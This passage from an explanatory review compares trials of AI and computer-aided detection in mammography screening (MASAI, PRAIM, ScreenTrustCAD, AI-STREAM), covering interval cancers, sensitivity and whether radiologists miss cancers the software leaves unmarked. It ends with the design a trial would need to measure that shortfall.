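CAD was also better at marking some cancers than others. In the study by Lehman and colleagues, radiologists using CAD found 1.2 cases of ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), an early form of cancer confined to the milk ducts, per 1,000 women, compared with 0.9 without it. They did not find more invasive cancers, which have spread into surrounding tissue. DCIS often shows up as specks of calcium, which early CAD marked readily. Software that mainly helps with one type of cancer can leave the overall detection rate almost unchanged. In this study, the overall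 rate was 4.1 per 1,000 both with and without CAD.

Lehman and colleagues raise the possibility that radiologists using CAD missed more of the cancers it left unmarked. They cite an experiment by Stephen Taplin's team in which radiologists were less likely to call visible masses and similar lesions abnormal if CAD had not marked them. They couldn't test this with their data, because the registries recorded whether a radiologist used CAD but not which cancers it marked. Sensitivity would stay flat whether radiologists dismissed CAD's marks, CAD marked cancers poorly, or radiologists searched less.

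### MASAI and its interval cancers

MASAI, the large Swedish randomised trial, tested much better software but also changed the number of readers. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. In the AI group, only cases with the top score of 10 went to two radiologists, and marks appeared only on cases scoring 8 or more.

The final results cover 105,915 women and come from Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. The detection rates in the first row of the table come from *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review.

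| | AI-supported reading | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI group did better with about 44% fewer readings. The trial met its main aim, which was to show that AI would not increase interval cancers by more than 20%. The difference in interval cancers could still be due to chance, since the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer that were larger than 2 cm (38 against 48), although the researchers report these counts only descriptively.

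The increase in sensitivity was statistically significant but is easy to misread, because the measure leaves out undiagnosed cancers. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. Radiologists using AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 appeared later. Random assignment should have put about the same number of women with cancer in each group, so most of the additional cancers probably had counterparts in the control group that were still undiagnosed at the end of follow-up.

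The next screen would find some of those counterparts. Others might grow too slowly ever to harm the woman, and finding those is overdiagnosis. If both groups had the 7.95 cancers per 1,000 known in the AI group, two readers without AI found about 63% of them rather than 74%. That makes the benefit of AI look larger, but its value to women depends on how many of the additional cancers were dangerous. Sensitivity rose for invasive cancer but not for in-situ cancer, which is somewhat reassuring.

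### PRAIM and its alerts

PRAIM, the German study reported in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women at 12 sites from July 2021 to February 2023. Two radiologists read each case, and each could choose whether to use a viewer with AI. A case counted as AI-supported if at least one radiologist used it.

Before reading, the radiologist could see a "normal" tag in the viewer on the 59% of cases in the AI-supported group that the software rated very unlikely to show cancer. The radiologist read the most suspicious 1.5% without marks. If the radiologist called one of these cases normal, an alert then showed the suspicious region and prompted them to reconsider. The remaining cases, about two in five, had neither a tag nor an alert.

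After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The recall rate was similar, at 37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without. More than half of the additional cancers were DCIS, which rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000. The smaller rise in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2, could be due to chance, so overdiagnosis is a more serious concern here than in MASAI.

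The adjustment matters because the radiologists could choose when to use the AI viewer. Some used it to read the cases tagged normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest, which left more of the cancers in the group without AI. The researchers learned of this during the study and changed their analysis to allow for it. Several checks supported the new method, but it doesn't protect against bias as well as random assignment does.

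The 204 cancers that radiologists found after accepting an alert made up about 12% of the cancers found in the AI group. The researchers say that radiologists would otherwise have missed these cancers, but this may overstate the gain, because a second radiologist also read each case and could have flagged some of the same women.

In PRAIM, the cases tagged normal bear most directly on unmarked cancers. Radiologists using AI spent a median of 16 seconds on them, compared with 30 seconds on cases with neither a tag nor an alert.

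| Cases that the AI classed as normal | AI group | Group without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Sent to a consensus meeting | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| Recalled | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |
| Cancers found per 10,000 cases | 1.3 | 2.3 |

Radiologists using AI found 20 cancers in these cases, but would have found about 36 at the rate in the group without AI. This difference would be expected if the tag made them search less or judge more leniently, and it is near the limit of what chance could produce. However, they sent the same share of these women to a consensus meeting and recalled slightly more of them, which is hard to reconcile with a less thorough search. The radiologists' choice of software could also explain the difference, if they used their usual viewer for cases that looked less straightforward. Some radiologists may also have seen the tag before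 reading without AI, because it appeared in the worklist.

Even if the tag caused the whole difference, the loss would be 16 cancers, far fewer than the 204 diagnosed after alerts. This comparison leaves out cancers that nobody found at screening. The researchers plan to follow the women for two to three years, which should reveal interval cancers among the normal-tagged cases and among the women whose alerts radiologists rejected.

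### Other recent trials

In the Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists and an AI read every mammogram separately. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that one radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists. The AI alone found 2% fewer than two radiologists, a difference that could be due to chance. Adding a radiologist to the AI therefore increased the number of cancers found by only about 6%. This suggests that the radiologist and the AI mostly found the same cancers, though radiologists also dismissed some cancers in consensus meetings.

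AI-STREAM, a study in South Korea's national programme, is closer to the situation the formula describes because one radiologist reads each mammogram. The detection rate was 5.01 per 1,000 without AI support and 5.70 with it, a rise of 13.8%, with no significant change in recalls.

The same review pooled MASAI, ScreenTrustCAD and AI-STREAM and found that AI increased the number of cancers detected by 13% on average, with an uncertainty range from 17% fewer to 55% more. It advised against using this figure because the trials tested different uses of AI. In MASAI, AI replaced some of the second radiologist's readings, in ScreenTrustCAD it replaced all of them, and in AI-STREAM it assisted a radiologist who would otherwise have worked alone.

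### How a gain and a shortfall can coexist

Modern trials compare AI-supported reading with standard screening, while the shortfall is the gap between AI-supported reading and the independent-detection estimate. Reading with AI can therefore be better than standard screening and still fall well short of the estimate.

A rough calculation for MASAI shows how far apart the two baselines are. It requires an estimate of the AI's standalone sensitivity. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms*, a Norwegian study of stored mammograms, reports that the software version used in MASAI gave its top score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening and 45.0% of the interval cancers. Applying those rates to the MASAI control group gives a standalone sensitivity of about 76%.

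| | Sensitivity |
|---|---|
| Two readers without AI (measured) | 73.8% |
| AI-supported reading (measured) | 80.5% |
| Either-detects count (rough calculation) | 86% |
| Independent-detection estimate (rough calculation) | 94% |

On these figures, AI-supported reading gained about 7 points over standard reading but fell about 13 points short of the independent-detection estimate. Shared difficulty would account for 8 of the 13. The other 5 would include losses from radiologists dismissing correct marks, from any additional misses of unmarked cancers, and from removing the second reader in most cases. If the estimate started from one reader instead of two, using the 63% sensitivity that Gommers's thesis reports for single Swedish readers, it would be about 91%, still well above the trial's result.

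These numbers can't be used to measure the shortfall, because the Norwegian women may differ from the Swedish ones. The score for a whole case may also come from a harmless region, as in the Dutch experiments, and a cut-off of 8, the score at which marks began in MASAI, would change every calculated figure.

The Norwegian study also shows why the estimate can rise faster than the real benefit. A newer version of the software gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, and to 44.5% of interval cancers, which was essentially unchanged. The update mainly improved the AI on cancers that radiologists were already finding, so its standalone sensitivity rose but the number of additional cancers it could help them find hardly changed.

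### What the trials leave out

Measuring the shortfall requires three results for comparable cancers: what readers find unaided, what the AI marks, and what readers find when they can see the AI's marks. MASAI reports assisted readings for one group of women and unaided readings for another, but its published results don't show which of the control group's cancers the AI would have marked. ScreenTrustCAD has unaided readings and standalone AI readings of the same women, but its radiologists made their initial readings without seeing the AI's marks. PRAIM has the advantage of having run its AI on both its assisted and unaided groups, but it didn't assign women at random and hasn't yet counted interval cancers.

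In an older laboratory study, *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD) of interval cancers*, 19 radiologists read 120 earlier mammograms with and without CAD. The only cancers in the set were interval cancers, which 31 of the women later developed, and CAD had marked 16 of them. The radiologists identified 32% of the cancers without CAD and 42% with it, about 25 points short of the 67% that independent detection would predict. The recall rate for women without cancer also rose, from 17% to 24%. The test was severe because every cancer in the set had already been missed by at least one reader.

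### Sorting interval cancers by what the AI marked

Interval cancers in a screening trial could show whether AI makes readers miss unmarked cancers. Researchers would run the same software on images from the AI-assisted group and the control group, whose radiologists never saw the software's output. They would then sort each group's interval cancers by whether the AI marked them in the right place.

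MASAI's rates correspond to about 93 interval cancers in the control group and 82 in the AI group. The next table uses these totals, but its split into marked and unmarked cancers is invented, except that the control group's split uses the Norwegian figure of 45%.

| Interval cancers | Control group | AI group, if readers search as before | AI group, if readers miss more unmarked cancers |
|---|---|---|---|
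| Marked by the AI | 42 | 31 | 22 |
| Not marked by the AI | 51 | 51 | 60 |
| Total | 93 | 82 | 82 |

A lower interval-cancer rate can't rule out harm from reduced search or false reassurance. The published drop from 93 interval cancers to 82 in the AI group could mean that AI helped radiologists find 11 marked cancers and did no harm elsewhere. It could also mean that AI helped them find 20 marked cancers but led them to miss 9 unmarked ones they would otherwise have found.

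Studies that sort interval cancers have so far mostly used images that radiologists read without AI. Kelly and colleagues found that the AI flagged 25% of the interval cancers in the British data. RSNA's *AI catches one third of interval breast cancers* (2025) describes a study of tomosynthesis, a form of mammography that builds up a view in slices. One patient, a 41-year-old woman, found a lump ten months after a clear screen. When researchers ran the AI on her earlier images, it marked the place where the cancer appeared, with scores of 81 and 75 in the two views. Cases like hers show what a mark could have added, but they can't show how a radiologist would have responded to it, or what the same radiologist would have done about a cancer the AI hadn't marked.

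The MASAI team is working on a comparison close to the one needed. *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* reports that Kristina Lång, who leads the trial, told AuntMinnie her team was running the AI on the control group's mammograms and reviewing the interval cancers. None of the trials described here has yet published interval cancers from both groups sorted by whether the AI had marked them.

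That comparison would still be confounded, because most cases in the AI group that scored below 10 had one reader instead of two. If unmarked interval cancers were more common there, the lack of a second reader could be the reason. Reviewers could remove some of the noise by excluding cancers that are invisible even in hindsight, which can be the majority. In the Swiss programme described in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, radiologists saw no sign of the cancer on 82 of 119 earlier mammograms.

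A trial designed to measure the shortfall would randomly assign women to have their images read with or without AI, using the same number of readers (one or two) in each group. It would run one version of the software on everyone's images at one cut-off, record where the marks fell, and follow all the women through the next screening round. The control group would provide the sensitivity of unaided readers, the sensitivity of the software alone, and the number of cancers that either detected. The AI group would provide the sensitivity of aided readers. The difference between the groups in the number of cancers per 1,000 women that the software didn't mark and readers missed would show how many misses the AI had added.

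The trial would also have to be very large. By the rough calculation above, the AI would have left about 85 of the known cancers in MASAI's control group without a top score, and radiologists found around 40% of those. With 85 such cancers in each group, a trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a loss of about 20 percentage points. It could detect a loss as large as the 32 points in the experiment by Taib and colleagues, but not the 4-point loss in the original British CAD trial. Detecting a 4-point loss would require a trial of well over two million women. EDITH, the British trial of 660,000 women, could detect a loss of about 10 points if its three groups are equal in size and its researchers also run the software on the images that people read without it.
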